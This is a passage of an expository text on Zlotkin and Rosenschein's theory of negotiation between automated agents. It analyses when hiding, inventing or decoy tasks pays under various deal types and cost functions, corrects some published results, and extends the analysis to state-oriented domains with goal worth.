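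Whether a lie is discovered depends on what the agents can check. The 1989 paper assumes that agents can monitor each other's commitments, so B can check that A has delivered a letter that B handed over. But it also assumes that false information can be discovered only during the negotiation. Under these assumptions nobody discovers a hidden letter, because nobody watches the postman deliver it later. A phantom letter is discovered only if the deal assigns it to the other agent, who then asks for it. A decoy is never discovered, because the liar hands over a letter. The assumption that lies never come out later is a strong one for software, whose actions often leave records. An audit of A's deliveries would expose both hidden and phantom letters.

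Zlotkin and Rosenschein allow a penalty for an agent caught lying. If the penalty is infinite, even a tiny chance of discovery makes a lie irrational. A finite penalty is enough if the penalty multiplied by the probability of discovery exceeds the average gain from the lie. No penalty can deter what they call a "safe" lie, one with no risk of discovery.

It is less clear what the penalty would be. The agents have no money to pay a fine, and a ban from future negotiations would not deter them in a theory that treats each negotiation in isolation. Someone outside the model has to impose the penalty, perhaps whoever enforces the agents' commitments.

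### Hiding a letter

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the example of an 8 km ring road to show how an agent can gain by hiding a letter. The post office and seven addresses, numbered 1 to 7, stand 1 km apart around the ring. Agent A has letters for addresses 1 and 5, and agent B has one for address 4. Address 4 is on the far side of the ring, so B has to walk 8 km to get there and back. A also has to walk 8 km, whether it goes all the way round or makes separate trips of 2 km to address 1 and 6 km to address 5.

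If both agents are honest, one of them can deliver all three letters in one walk round the ring. Dividing the letters would save less walking, so they toss a coin to decide who goes. Each expects to walk 4 km instead of 8, so each has an expected utility of 4.

Now suppose A hides the letter for address 1. It then appears to need to walk only 6 km on its own. If the agents can make only pure deals, A can no longer be the one to go round the ring, because it would not agree to walk 8 km when it appears to need only 6. B has to walk 8 km in any case and can pass address 5 on the way. The only deal left in the negotiation set has B deliver both declared letters. A walks to address 1 and back, and gets a utility of 8 − 2 = 6.

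A gains 2 km from the lie, while B's expected utility falls from 4 to zero. Neither agent gets the other 2 km because A walks that distance to deliver the letter to address 1. B could have delivered that letter without walking any farther if it had known about it.

With mixed deals the same lie backfires. The declared costs are 6 km for A, 8 km for B and 8 km for the combined job, so the formula for all-or-nothing deals has A do the declared round with probability (8 + 6 − 8)/16 = 3/8. When A does the round, it can drop off the hidden letter on the way. When B does it, A still has to walk 2 km to address 1. A's expected cost is

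3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25

and its utility is 3.75, less than the 4 it would get by being honest. The lie lowers A's chance of walking round the ring from 1/2 to 3/8, which saves it 1 km on average. But delivering the hidden letter separately costs it 1.25 km on average.

### Inventing a letter

In the phantom-letter example, one road leads from the post office to address *a*, a 4 km round trip, and another leads to address *b*, a 2 km round trip. Both agents have letters for both addresses, so each would travel 6 km alone. The best pure deals send one agent to *a*, which saves it 2 km, and the other to *b*, which saves it 4 km. As in the carpool, no pure deal splits the saving equally. Yagodnick and Rosenschein, in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, note that a random choice between the two deals still gives each agent an expected utility of 3.

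Suppose agent 1 claims to have another letter, for an address *c* that lies 3 km beyond *b*. Its apparent stand-alone cost rises to 12 km. Agent 2 will not agree to serve *b* and *c*, because that would take 8 km and it can deliver all its own letters in 6 km. The pure deal with the highest product of utilities therefore sends agent 2 to *a* and agent 1 to *b* and *c*. Agent 1 walks only to *b* and back, a total of 2 km, so the lie raises its utility from 3 to 4. Agent 2 can check that its own letter reached *b*, but it cannot detect the lie because it cannot check what agent 1 did with a letter from agent 1's bag.

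An all-or-nothing deal makes this lie unprofitable and risky. The declared costs are 12 km for agent 1, 6 km for agent 2 and 12 km for the combined job, so agent 1 has to do the whole job with probability (12 + 12 − 6)/24 = 3/4. Claiming more work has increased its share of the real job, which is only 6 km long. It expects to walk 4.5 km, and its true utility falls to 1.5. With probability 1/4, agent 2 gets the whole job and discovers that the letter to *c* doesn't exist.

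Allowing other mixed deals does not help the lying agent here. A product-maximising mechanism has to give each agent half of the apparent 6 km saving, or 3 km, and only the all-or-nothing deal does this. In a lottery over who goes to *a* and who goes to *b* and *c*, agent 2 would save at most 2 km, even if it always took the shorter trip.

Without a penalty, this lie would still fail, but other phantom tasks might benefit an agent on average. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under mixed deals every phantom task carries some risk of discovery when costs are subadditive, so a large enough penalty deters all of them.

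### Why fixed divisions invite lies

With pure deals, agents have only a few ways to divide the work. In both examples, two of these are equally good, and honest agents choose between them with a coin toss. A lie that makes one of the two unacceptable guarantees the liar the other. Mixed deals use lotteries, which make the set of deals continuous, so the mechanism can respond to a changed declaration by adjusting a probability. On the ring, hiding a letter lowers A's declared cost by a quarter, and under mixed deals it also lowers A's chance of doing the round by a quarter.

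An agent can sometimes steer the choice of a pure deal as effectively by claiming less work as by claiming more. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that on the two roads to *a* and *b*, agent 1 can also get a utility of 4 by hiding its letter for *b*. Its apparent stand-alone cost is then 4 km, and the deal with the highest product sends agent 2 to *a* and agent 1 to *b*, where agent 1 delivers its hidden letter along with agent 2's.

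This lie can pay even when the agents use lotteries. Two mixed deals now give each agent an apparent utility of 2:

- In the all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 does the declared job of 6 km with probability 1/3 and otherwise walks 2 km to deliver its hidden letter. Its true utility is 2⅔, which is less than the 3 it would get from honesty.
- In the other deal, agent 1 goes to *b* and agent 2 to *a* with probability 1. Agent 1's true utility is 4.

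If the mechanism picks between these deals at random, the liar expects 3⅓ and gains from hiding.

In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered hidden and phantom letters and proved that no safe lie pays if negotiation over mixed deals always ends in an all-or-nothing deal. They conjectured that the same was true without this condition. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) disproved the conjecture by showing that hiding letters can pay under mixed deals. To prevent this, designers have to restrict the agents to all-or-nothing deals, and even these do not stop every decoy.

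### What lying costs the designers

A designer might reply that a liar on the ring needs to know what is in B's bag. But this gives the designer a reason to find out. Suppose the agents use pure deals, and A knows only that B has a single letter, equally likely to be for address 4 or address 1. If it is for address 1, honest agents can save 2 km between them by having only one of them go there, and a coin toss gives each an expected saving of 1 km. If A hides its own letter for address 1, the declared tasks no longer overlap, no deal saves anything, and both agents walk alone. A's utility in each case is:

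| B's letter is for | A is honest | A hides its letter |
|---|---|---|
| address 4 | 4 | 6 |
| address 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding is worth an average of 3 kilometres of walking to A, and honesty 2.5, so A should lie, even though half the time the lie will prevent an agreement that would have helped both agents. If A could find out the address on B's letter first, it would lie only when that address was 4, and would average 3.5. A would therefore accept up to half a kilometre's worth of extra effort to find out.

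Lying can also leave both agents worse off, as the example with two roads shows. If both agents hide their letters for *b*, a coin toss sends one of them to *a*, but both have to walk to *b*. Together they walk 8 km instead of 6. With pure deals, the expected savings of agents 1 and 2 are:

| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 hides its letter for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is honest | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
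| Agent 1 hides its letter for *b* | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |

In this encounter, an agent that hides its letter never does worse than if it had been honest, and it does better if its opponent is honest. But if both agents hide their letters, each saves less than if both had been honest.

A promise by all the companies to build honest agents would therefore not be stable under these rules. Another reason for designers to want honesty is that it takes the least computation of any strategy, as the 1989 paper notes. An honest agent only has to announce its own list of tasks.

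## When is honesty the best strategy in sharing tasks?

Whether a lie helps an agent depends on the map as well as on the type of deal. The phantom letter for address *c* helped agent 1 under pure deals because *c* lay beyond *b* on the same road, so the agent going to *c* would pass *b* anyway. If *c* had stood at the end of its own 4 km road, agent 1 would have gained nothing by inventing the letter. The agents could have sent agent 1 to *c* and *a* or to *c* and *b*, and would still have tossed a coin to choose.

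In *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993) looked for properties of the cost function that settle such cases in general. They found three conditions, each stricter than the one before.

### Three classes of cost function

Subadditivity, the condition behind the equal split of savings, can be written as

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*)

The postmen's costs are subadditive because a postman returns to the post office after each round. Without the return trip, subadditivity can fail. Suppose couriers finish at their last address, and two addresses lie 1 km from the depot in opposite directions. Either delivery alone is a 1 km walk, but a courier who makes both walks 3 km. Two couriers with one parcel each therefore have nothing to gain from giving both parcels to one of them.

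Costs are concave if a set of tasks *Z* never adds more to a set *Y* than it adds to a smaller set *X* contained in *Y*:

*c*(*Y* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*Y*) ≤ *c*(*X* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*X*)

Concave cost functions are now called submodular. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture for submodular valuations* (2019) defines them as functions where giving a machine more tasks never increases, and may reduce, the amount that another task would add to its cost. Concave costs are always subadditive, as we can see by letting *X* be the empty set.

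The postmen's costs are concave if the roads form a tree, meaning there is only one route between any two places. Adding an address then lengthens a postman's trip by twice the distance from that address to the nearest point on the existing route. If the postman had more letters to begin with, the route would cover more of the tree, so that distance could only be the same or shorter.

On a map with loops, concavity can fail. For example, suppose a 7 km ring road passes the post office and then addresses *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* and *g*, spaced 1 km apart along it. Another address, *h*, is inside the ring, and 1 km roads connect it to the post office and to *d*. A postman with letters for *d*, *e*, *f* and *g* walks out through *g* and returns from *d* through *h*, a round of 6 km. A letter for *h* adds no distance to this round. But a postman with letters for all six addresses on the ring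 walks 7 km around it, and a letter for *h* then adds 2 km.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein find the same effect in a puzzle with pegs and holes, where picking up a peg counts as one operation and putting one down counts as another. Holes 2 and 3 contain pegs, and an agent has to fill hole 1, which takes two operations. Having to empty hole 3 as well adds no operations, because the agent can use that peg to fill hole 1. But if the agent already has to empty hole 2, it can fill hole 1 with the peg from hole 2, and emptying hole 3 then takes two more operations.

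Costs are modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of what they share:

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) = *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*)

Since doing nothing costs zero, this means that each task has a fixed cost, and a set of tasks costs the sum of its members. The papers' example is a fax domain, in which an agent pays for each connection and can then send any number of faxes over it. A postman's costs are also modular on a star, where every address has its own road from the post office, and the carpool is a star of this kind.

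Zlotkin and Rosenschein also call costs modular in a town where roads of equal length join every pair of places, but those costs are concave and not modular. If each road is 1 km long, a round trip to one address is 2 km and a round trip to two is 3 km, whereas the formula for modular costs gives 4 km for two.

Their classification of database queries needs a correction too. In this domain, agents query a shared database, and the cost is the smallest number of operations that produces all the answers. The 1996 paper states without proof that these costs are concave. This is true if each query has one fixed list of steps and agents save by sharing steps. It can fail if there are several ways to answer a query. Suppose a database holds three lists of employees: women, people paid over $50,000, and people with more than ten years' service. Finding the names that two lists have in common takes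 one operation. Consider three queries:

- *x* asks for the people on all three lists.
- *y* asks for the women paid over $50,000.
- *z* asks for the people paid over $50,000 with more than ten years' service.

Query *x* takes two operations, and either *y* or *z* can serve as its first step. Adding *z* to *x* alone therefore requires no extra operations. But *x* and *y* together also take two operations, and adding *z* to them requires a third.

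| Setting | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faxes; postmen on a star | yes | yes | yes |
| Postmen on a tree | yes | yes | not always |
| Database queries with fixed steps | yes | yes | not always |
| Database queries with a choice of steps | yes | not always | not always |
| Postmen on any map; pegs and holes | yes | not always | not always |
| One-way delivery | not always | not always | not always |

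### Which lies can pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein combined the three classes of cost with the three types of deal and the three kinds of lie. In the table below, "can pay" means that an agent gains by lying to an honest opponent in at least one encounter. "Never" means that no such encounter exists. "Penalty" means that the liar always risks discovery, so a large enough penalty deters the lie. The mechanism is always product-maximising.

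| Costs | Deals | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | can pay (published as "never") | penalty | can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | can pay | penalty | can pay |
| Concave | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | can pay (published as "never") | never | never |
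| Concave | Mixed | can pay | never | never |
| Modular | Pure | can pay | never | never |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | can pay (published as "never") | never | never |
| Modular | Mixed | can pay | never | never |

Four theorems and four examples were enough to fill the original 27 cells because many results carry over from one class to another. If a type of lie is never profitable with subadditive costs, it is never profitable with concave or modular costs, which are special cases. An example of a profitable lie on a star also applies to every wider class.

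The central published result is that agents cannot benefit from lying when costs are concave and they use all-or-nothing deals. This holds when agents invent tasks but not when they hide them, so three cells in the table differ from the original.

### Why invented tasks do not pay when costs are concave

Let *a* and *b* be the stand-alone costs of agents 1 and 2, and *W* the cost of the combined job. Under an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 does everything with probability

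*p* = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2*W*

which is the earlier formula in a different form. Its expected cost is *pW*.

Now agent 1 adds some decoys to its declaration. Its apparent stand-alone cost becomes *a*′, the apparent cost of the combined job becomes *W*′, and the probability becomes *p*′ = ½ + (*a*′ − *b*)/2*W*′. If agent 1 has to do the whole job, it skips its own decoys and pays only *W*. Its true expected cost is therefore *p*′*W*, and the lie pays only if it makes *p*′ smaller than *p*. It does not pay if

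*W*(*a*′ − *b*) ≥ *W*′(*a* − *b*)

Concavity guarantees this. Let *k* = *W*′ − *W* be the cost that the decoys add to the combined job. Agent 1's own tasks are part of that job, so the decoys add at least *k* to the cost of those tasks, and *a*′ ≥ *a* + *k*. The left side is then at least *W*(*a* − *b*) + *Wk*, and the right side is *W*(*a* − *b*) + *k*(*a* − *b*). Since the combined job costs at least as much as agent 1's own tasks, *W* is at least *a*, and so at least *a* − *b*. The left side is therefore at least as large as the right.

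For example, suppose four 1 km roads form a star, each leading to one of addresses 1 to 4. Agent 1 has letters for all four addresses and agent 2 has letters for addresses 1 and 2, so *a* = 8, *b* = 4 and *W* = 8. If both are honest, agent 1 does the whole job with probability ¾, expects to walk 6 km, and saves 2 km. If agent 1 adds a decoy letter for a fifth address at the end of another 1 km road, *a*′ and *W*′ are both 10 and the probability rises to 4/5. Agent 1 then expects to walk 6.4 km and saves only 1.6 km.

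A second argument covers all mixed deals. Agent 2 gets half the apparent saving, *a*′ + *b* − *W*′. Because of concavity, decoys cannot reduce this saving, so agent 2 gets at least as much as it would against an honest opponent. The true total saving cannot rise, because the two agents still have to carry out all the real tasks. Agent 1 therefore gets at most half of the original saving, which is what it would have got by being honest.

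Declaring phantom tasks fails for the same reason, even without a penalty. Both arguments hold even if agent 2 lies, provided it can produce every task it declares. Decoys therefore do not help against an opponent that hides tasks or uses decoys of its own.

With pure deals, modularity is enough to keep an agent from gaining by claiming tasks it doesn't have, but concavity is not, as the phantom letter beyond *b* showed. When every task has a fixed cost, the saving comes only from tasks that both agents have. If agent 1 invents a task that agent 2 lacks and is assigned it, agent 1's apparent cost rises by the same amount with and without the deal, so its utility stays the same. If agent 2 is assigned the invented task, the mechanism credits agent 1 with a saving on work it never had. Claiming one of agent 2's real tasks only makes agent 1 liable for more of the shared work.

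### How a decoy pays without concavity

The ring with the inner address *h* shows what can go wrong when costs are only subadditive. Agent 1 has letters for *d*, *e*, *f* and *g*, so *a* = 6. Agent 2 has letters for *b* and *c* and can deliver them by walking out and back, so *b* = 4. The combined job is one walk around the ring, so *W* = 7. Honest agents split the total saving of 3 km equally, getting 1.5 km each. Agent 1 does the whole ring with probability 9/14.

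Suppose agent 1 declares a decoy letter for *h*. Agent 1 passes *h* on its way home, so *a*′ is still 6, but the combined job now appears to require 9 km of walking. The probability that agent 1 has to do the job falls to 11/18. If it does the job, it ignores *h* and walks only 7 km, so its expected walk is about 4.28 km and its expected saving is 1.72 km. If agent 2 has to do the job, agent 1 writes a letter for *h* and hands it over. Agent 2 therefore walks 9 km with probability 7/18, and its expected saving is only 0.5 km. The lie reduces agent 2's expected saving by 1 km, much more than the 0.22 km that agent 1 gains, because agent 2 may have to deliver a pointless letter.

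If agent 1 could not produce the letter, the lie would be a phantom, and agent 2 would discover it with probability 7/18. A penalty equivalent to more than 4/7 km of walking would then leave agent 1 with no average gain from lying.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that agent 1 can use this trick without knowing agent 2's addresses, as long as it knows that its own stand-alone cost is the larger. It can then choose decoys along its own route, so that *a*′ = *a*. These decoys never reduce *W*. Because *a* is greater than *b*, a larger *W*′ brings *p*′ = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2*W*′ closer to a half, which lowers agent 1's expected cost. If the decoys add nothing to the combined job, agent 1 is no worse off. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a "default" lie.

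An agent can gain only a limited amount from a default decoy. Subadditivity keeps *W*′ from exceeding *a* + *b*, and at that limit agent 1 gets *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the true saving instead of half. In the ring example, that is 1.8 km of the 3 km saved.

Nevertheless, the default decoy weakens the defence that a liar needs detailed information about its opponent. A courier company with far more parcels than its rival may already know enough to use it. The decoy also works for database queries when there is a choice of steps. Suppose agent 1 needs query *x*, agent 2 needs query *y*, and both need an unrelated query that takes one operation. Then *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *W* = 3, and honesty saves agent 1 one operation on average. If agent 1 also claims to need *z*, its own apparent workload stays at 3 but the combined workload rises to 4, and its expected saving rises to 1.125. Designers who relied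 on the paper's classification would have expected this lie to fail.

It is not always necessary to check that the whole domain is concave. The proof for decoys uses concavity only to compare what the invented tasks add to agent 1's tasks with what they add to the combined job. Yagodnick and Rosenschein therefore define an encounter that is concave "at" a particular agent, and show that decoys do not benefit that agent even if the whole domain is not concave.

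### Hidden tasks are harder to stop

Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that hiding a task can benefit an agent under general mixed deals, even when costs are modular. In their example, six roads, each 1 km long, form a star and lead to addresses *a* to *f*. Agent 1 has letters for every address except *b*, and agent 2 has letters for every address except *f*. Each would walk 10 km alone, and the combined job is 12 km, so each saves 4 km if both are honest.

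Suppose agent 1 hides its letter for *a*. Its declared cost is then 8 km, and each agent appears to save 3 km. Under one mixed deal that gives this saving, agent 1 serves *a* and *f* with probability ¾, and *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* with probability ¼. In the first case it delivers the hidden letter along with agent 2's letter for *a* and walks 4 km. In the second it needs an extra trip to *a* and walks 10 km. It walks 5.5 km on average, so the lie raises its expected saving from 4 km to 4.5 km.

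Under an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 does the whole job with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes a separate trip to *a*. It walks about 6.17 km on average and saves only 3.83 km, so honesty is better.

The liar's gain under mixed deals depends on which deal the mechanism picks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that a random choice between these two deals would still save the liar more than 4 km. But other mixed deals also appear to save each agent 3 km, and many of them probably send agent 1 to addresses other than *a*. If the mechanism chose evenly among all the tied deals, the liar's average saving would again be 3.83 km. The earlier example of two roads, where agent 1 hid its letter for *b*, is better evidence that hiding a letter can benefit an agent under mixed deals, because only two deals tie there and the liar gains even if the mechanism chooses between them at random.

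All-or-nothing deals do not always prevent hiding either. Return to the star with four roads, where honest agent 1 saves 2 km. Suppose it hides its letter for address 1. Its declared cost falls from 8 km to 6 km. The combined job is still 8 km, because agent 2 also has a letter for address 1. Agent 1 now has to do the whole job with probability 5/8 instead of ¾. With probability 3/8 it stays behind and walks 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected cost is

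5/8 × 8 + 3/8 × 2 = 5.75

so it saves 2.25 km and the lie pays. Agent 2's saving falls from 2 km to 1 km. Since this is a star, hiding can pay even with modular costs, the best-behaved class. The example also contradicts the 1989 claim that no safe lie pays when negotiation ends in an all-or-nothing deal.

Both proofs in the 1996 paper that are meant to rule this out contain a gap. The proof for subadditive costs ends by replacing one factor of a product with a smaller number. The other factor is *b* − *a*, so the step is valid only if agent 1's stand-alone cost is no larger than agent 2's. The proof for concave costs shows that hiding lowers the liar's apparent utility, but not that it lowers the liar's true utility. In the star with four roads, agent 1's apparent saving falls from 2 km to 1 km while its true saving rises to 2.25 km.

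On a star we can work out exactly when hiding pays. Let *h* now stand for the cost of the trip that agent 1 conceals. If agent 2 has no letter for the same address, hiding makes no difference to agent 1's expected cost. If agent 2 does have one, agent 1's gain is

*h*(*a* − *h* − *b*)/2*W*

The gain from hiding a letter is positive if agent 1's remaining letters still require more travel than all of agent 2's. Agent 1 will then probably have to do the whole job and can deliver the hidden letter on the way. In the star with four roads, the gain is 2 × (8 − 2 − 4)/16 = 0.25 km. In the star with six roads, *a* − *h* is 8 and *b* is 10, so agent 1 loses about 0.17 km by hiding the letter. Neither parent in the carpool would gain by hiding the trip to school X, because neither would still have more driving than the other after hiding it.

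An agent with much more to do than its opponent therefore has a default way to hide tasks as well as a default decoy. On a star graph, it can hide any letter as long as the route for its remaining letters is longer than the other agent's entire route. Hiding the letter never hurts the agent, and it helps if the other agent has a letter for the same address.

The part of the subadditive proof that still holds shows that, under all-or-nothing deals, an agent never gains by hiding tasks if its stand-alone cost is no larger than its opponent's. If costs are also concave, such an agent cannot gain by combining hidden tasks with decoys, because the decoys only make it more likely to be given all the tasks. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium when two agents have equal stand-alone costs and concave cost functions.

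For modular costs, a different lottery gives the stronger result that honesty is a dominant strategy. Each agent keeps the tasks that only it has declared, and a fair coin decides which agent does all the tasks that both have declared. In the star with four roads, they would toss the coin for addresses 1 and 2, and each would still expect to save 2 km. If agent 1 hid its letter for address 1, it would lose the 50% chance that agent 2 would deliver it. If it invented a letter, it would gain nothing and might have to deliver one of agent 2's. The same reasoning holds whatever agent 2 declares. This lottery is not one of the papers' three types of deal, because the agents do not exchange their entire parts.

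### What the results assume

All of these results assume that the cost function is common knowledge. An agent can lie about which letters it has, but not about the length of a road or how fast it walks. Elsewhere in mechanism design, costs are often private. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture for submodular valuations*, for example, studies machines that can misstate what any bundle of tasks would cost them. The table does not cover private costs, such as those of a courier with a private contract for cheap fuel.

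The published guarantees also hold only for Nash equilibrium, except where the argument proves a stronger guarantee, as it does for decoys. They cover encounters between two agents. Yagodnick and Rosenschein extend the table to larger groups, but they also extend the theorem about hiding, which needs the same correction there.

### The risk and delay of all-or-nothing deals

If a complete guarantee of honesty required all-or-nothing deals, it would also add risk and delay. In the star with six roads, each agent could serve three addresses and walk exactly 6 km. Under an all-or-nothing deal, a coin toss decides which agent walks 12 km and which stays at home, and the last letter arrives after 11 km of walking instead of 5.

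The winner of an all-or-nothing lottery gets all the savings, and the loser gets none, because the combined job takes at least as much work as the loser's own tasks. On the ring, agent 1 has a 64% chance of walking 7 km, although it would walk 6 km without a deal. If agent 1 were a delivery robot whose battery lasted 6.5 km, it could do its own round but could not accept this lottery. The theory rules out such limits by assuming that any agent can carry out any finite set of tasks.

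For a company that negotiates often, the risk largely averages out. Over a hundred independent encounters like the one on the ring, agent 1 would walk an average of 450 km in total, with a standard deviation of about 34 km, compared with 600 km if it worked alone. The objection is more serious when encounters are rare and the jobs are large. Delay does not average out this way, because one agent does all the work in every encounter while the other stands idle.

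According to the published table, all-or-nothing deals made up for this risk and delay by protecting against hidden tasks in a way that general mixed deals could not. In the corrected table, the rows for the two types of deal are identical within each class of costs. All-or-nothing deals still have one advantage, which is that only the agent with the larger stand-alone cost can gain by hiding a task. With general mixed deals, an agent can gain even when the two costs are equal, as in the example with two roads.

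## What changes when one agent's actions affect another's goals?

One agent's actions can hinder or help another as a side effect, as happens with a couple who share one car. On a workday, they can both get to work if the husband drives his wife to her office and then continues to his own, but this adds driving he would not have to do if he were alone in the world. At the weekend, he needs the car out of the garage before he can start his carpentry. His wife saves him from moving it by driving to a baseball game, which she does for her own reasons and without being asked.

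### States, goals and joint plans

Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a state-oriented domain by four things:

- the set of all possible states of the world;
- a list of agents;
- a set of joint plans, each of which moves the world from one state to another;
- the cost of each agent's role in each joint plan.

An agent that does nothing in a plan incurs no cost. As in task sharing, a role costs the same whichever agent performs it.

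An encounter consists of an initial state *s* and a goal for each agent, *G*₁ and *G*₂. A goal is the set of final states that the agent would accept. On a workday, the wife's goal contains every state in which she is at her office, wherever the car is. A joint plan satisfies both agents if it ends in a state that belongs to both goals. Each agent commits only to its own role and may have its own reasons for playing it, so the agents do not need a common purpose.

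Each goal must be a fixed set of states. This rules out a goal such as "agent 2 must fail, whatever it wants", because agent 1 could not list the acceptable states without knowing what agent 2 wants. But if agent 1 knows agent 2's goal, *G*₂, it can adopt the goal of reaching any state outside *G*₂.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that every task-oriented domain is also a state-oriented domain. The postmen can be described using states that specify where every letter and every postman is. A postman's goal is then the set of all states in which he is back at the post office and his own letters are in the right mailboxes. This is a special case because his round moves only the letters he carries, so it cannot affect another postman's goal unless the two have exchanged letters.

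A limit on a shared resource is enough to let one agent's actions interfere with another's goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a delivery domain in which trucks carry containers between warehouses with limited space. One agent may unload a container into the last space that another agent needed.

### The slotted blocks world

Most examples in the theory of state-oriented domains use a table with a limited number of slots, each of which can hold a stack of blocks. An agent can hold only one block at a time. It can pick up the top block of a stack or put down the block it is holding, and each of these operations costs 1.

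Suppose a white block is in slot 1 and a black block is in slot 2. Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent could achieve its goal by itself in four operations. Agent 1, for example, would move the black block to slot 3 and then the white block to slot 2. If they work together, each agent can pick up one block and put it down in the other slot, so both achieve their goals with two operations each instead of four.

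The agents save even more when they have to reverse a stack of two blocks. An agent working alone has to move both blocks out of the slot and then back in the opposite order, which takes eight operations. Two agents can do it in four, because one can hold the top block while the other lifts the bottom one.

In task sharing with subadditive costs, one agent can do the whole job at a total cost no higher than if two agents split it. In the blocks world, giving all the work to one agent can double the total cost, so the agents have to negotiate over joint plans in which both of them work.

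### When can two agents agree?

A pure deal in a state-oriented domain is a joint plan that satisfies both agents' goals. A mixed deal again adds a lottery over who plays which role. For now, agents still measure utility relative to their stand-alone costs.

The negotiation set can be empty because the two goals have no state in common, or because the agents can't reach any state that satisfies both. Even if they can reach one, doing so may cost too much.

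Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1990), in *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains*, set out to find exactly when agreement is possible, and the 1996 paper gives a proof. Let *a* and *b* be the stand-alone costs of agents 1 and 2, and number the agents so that *a* is no larger than *b*. Take a joint plan that satisfies both goals, and let *r* be the cost of its cheaper role and *R* the cost of its dearer one. The negotiation set contains at least one deal exactly when some such plan meets two conditions:

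- The sum condition is *r* + *R* ≤ *a* + *b*. The two roles together cost no more than the two agents would pay separately.
- The min condition is *r* ≤ *a*. The cheaper role costs no more than the smaller stand-alone cost.

To see that both conditions are necessary, suppose the agents accept some lottery over the two roles. Their expected costs add up to *r* + *R*, since the total cost is the same whichever agent plays which role. Neither agent accepts an expected cost above its stand-alone cost, so *r* + *R* cannot exceed *a* + *b*. Each agent's expected cost is a weighted average of *r* and *R*, so it is at least *r*. Agent 1 would therefore refuse the deal if *r* were larger than *a*.

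Now suppose a plan meets both conditions, and give agent 1 the cheaper role. If *R* is no larger than *b*, both agents accept this without a lottery. If *R* is larger than *b*, agent 2 needs some relief, so let agent 1 play the dearer role with probability

(*a* − *r*) / (*R* − *r*)

This is a valid probability because *r* ≤ *a* ≤ *b* < *R*. It raises agent 1's expected cost to *a*, which agent 1 still accepts. Agent 2's expected cost is the rest of the total, *r* + *R* − *a*, which the sum condition keeps at or below *b*.

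At least one acceptable deal is also Pareto optimal. Among the plans that meet both conditions, any plan with the lowest total cost gives such a deal. If another deal were better for one agent and no worse for the other, its plan would have a lower total cost. Both agents would also accept that deal, so its plan would meet both conditions. This contradicts the first plan having the lowest total cost.

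The theorem also explains why the negotiation set is never empty in task sharing. One possible joint plan is for each agent to do its own tasks. The roles in that plan cost exactly *a* and *b*, so the plan always meets both conditions.

In other domains, the min condition can prevent a deal that would save work overall. Suppose that agent 1 would do 1 unit of work alone and agent 2 would do 9, and that every plan satisfying both goals has two roles that take 4 units each. The agents would do 8 units in total instead of 10, but no lottery can bring agent 1's expected work below 4. Agent 1 refuses the deal because it would do 3 extra units. Agent 2 would save 5, so it could compensate agent 1 if they had money.

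### When each agent needs the other's block

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which the sum condition fails even though the agents' goals are compatible. A white block is in slot 1, a black block is in slot 2, and two grey blocks are in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2, but not directly on the table. Agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, also not directly on the table.

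Acting alone, each agent needs only two operations. Agent 1 would pick up the white block and put it on the black one, and agent 2 would pick up the black block and put it on the white one. But each plan uses the other agent's block as a base, and the base has to stay where it is. To satisfy both goals, the agents have to put a grey block under each of the other two. This means moving all four blocks, which takes at least eight operations.

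The agents can manage with exactly eight operations, counting each pick-up and each put-down as one. One agent picks up the white block and holds it. The other moves a grey block to slot 1, puts the black block on top of it, and moves the second grey block to slot 2. The first agent then puts the white block on the second grey block. One role takes two operations and the other takes six.

This meets the min condition, because the lower role cost is no more than either agent's stand-alone cost. It fails the sum condition, because the roles cost 8 in total and the stand-alone costs add up to only 4. If the agents toss a fair coin for the roles, each has an expected cost of 4, twice its stand-alone cost. Under the definition of utility from task sharing, they cannot reach an agreement.

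### Worth as a new baseline

That conclusion is often unreasonable. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, three agents need a communication line that only two can use at once. Two of them need it for two units of time, and the third needs it for three. Using the line is free, and waiting costs 1 per unit. Each agent could achieve its goal at no cost if it were alone, so any wait gives it a negative utility. But the line can't serve all three at once, and nobody can finish in less than two units, so the agents must wait at least two units in total. If every agent rejects any deal that costs it more than acting alone, they reach no agreement and nobody uses the line.

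An agent might well accept a short wait as the price of sharing the line. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore replace the stand-alone cost with the worth of the goal, *w*ᵢ, which is the highest expected cost that agent *i* would pay to achieve it. The utility of a deal becomes

Utilityᵢ = *w*ᵢ − expected costᵢ

The theorem and its proof still hold if we replace each stand-alone cost with the agent's worth. The sum condition then requires the total cost of the roles to be no more than the sum of the two worths, and the min condition requires the cheaper role to cost no more than the smaller worth.

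In the example with the grey blocks, suppose the goal is worth 3 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. The agents can now agree, because both worths are above 2 and they add up to 9, one more than the cost of the plan. That leaves one unit of utility to share. As in task sharing, an equal split maximizes the product of their utilities, so each should gain ½.

A lottery achieves this by giving agent 1 the role that costs 2 with probability 7/8 and the role that costs 6 with probability 1/8. The expected costs are:

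- agent 1: 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6 = 2.5
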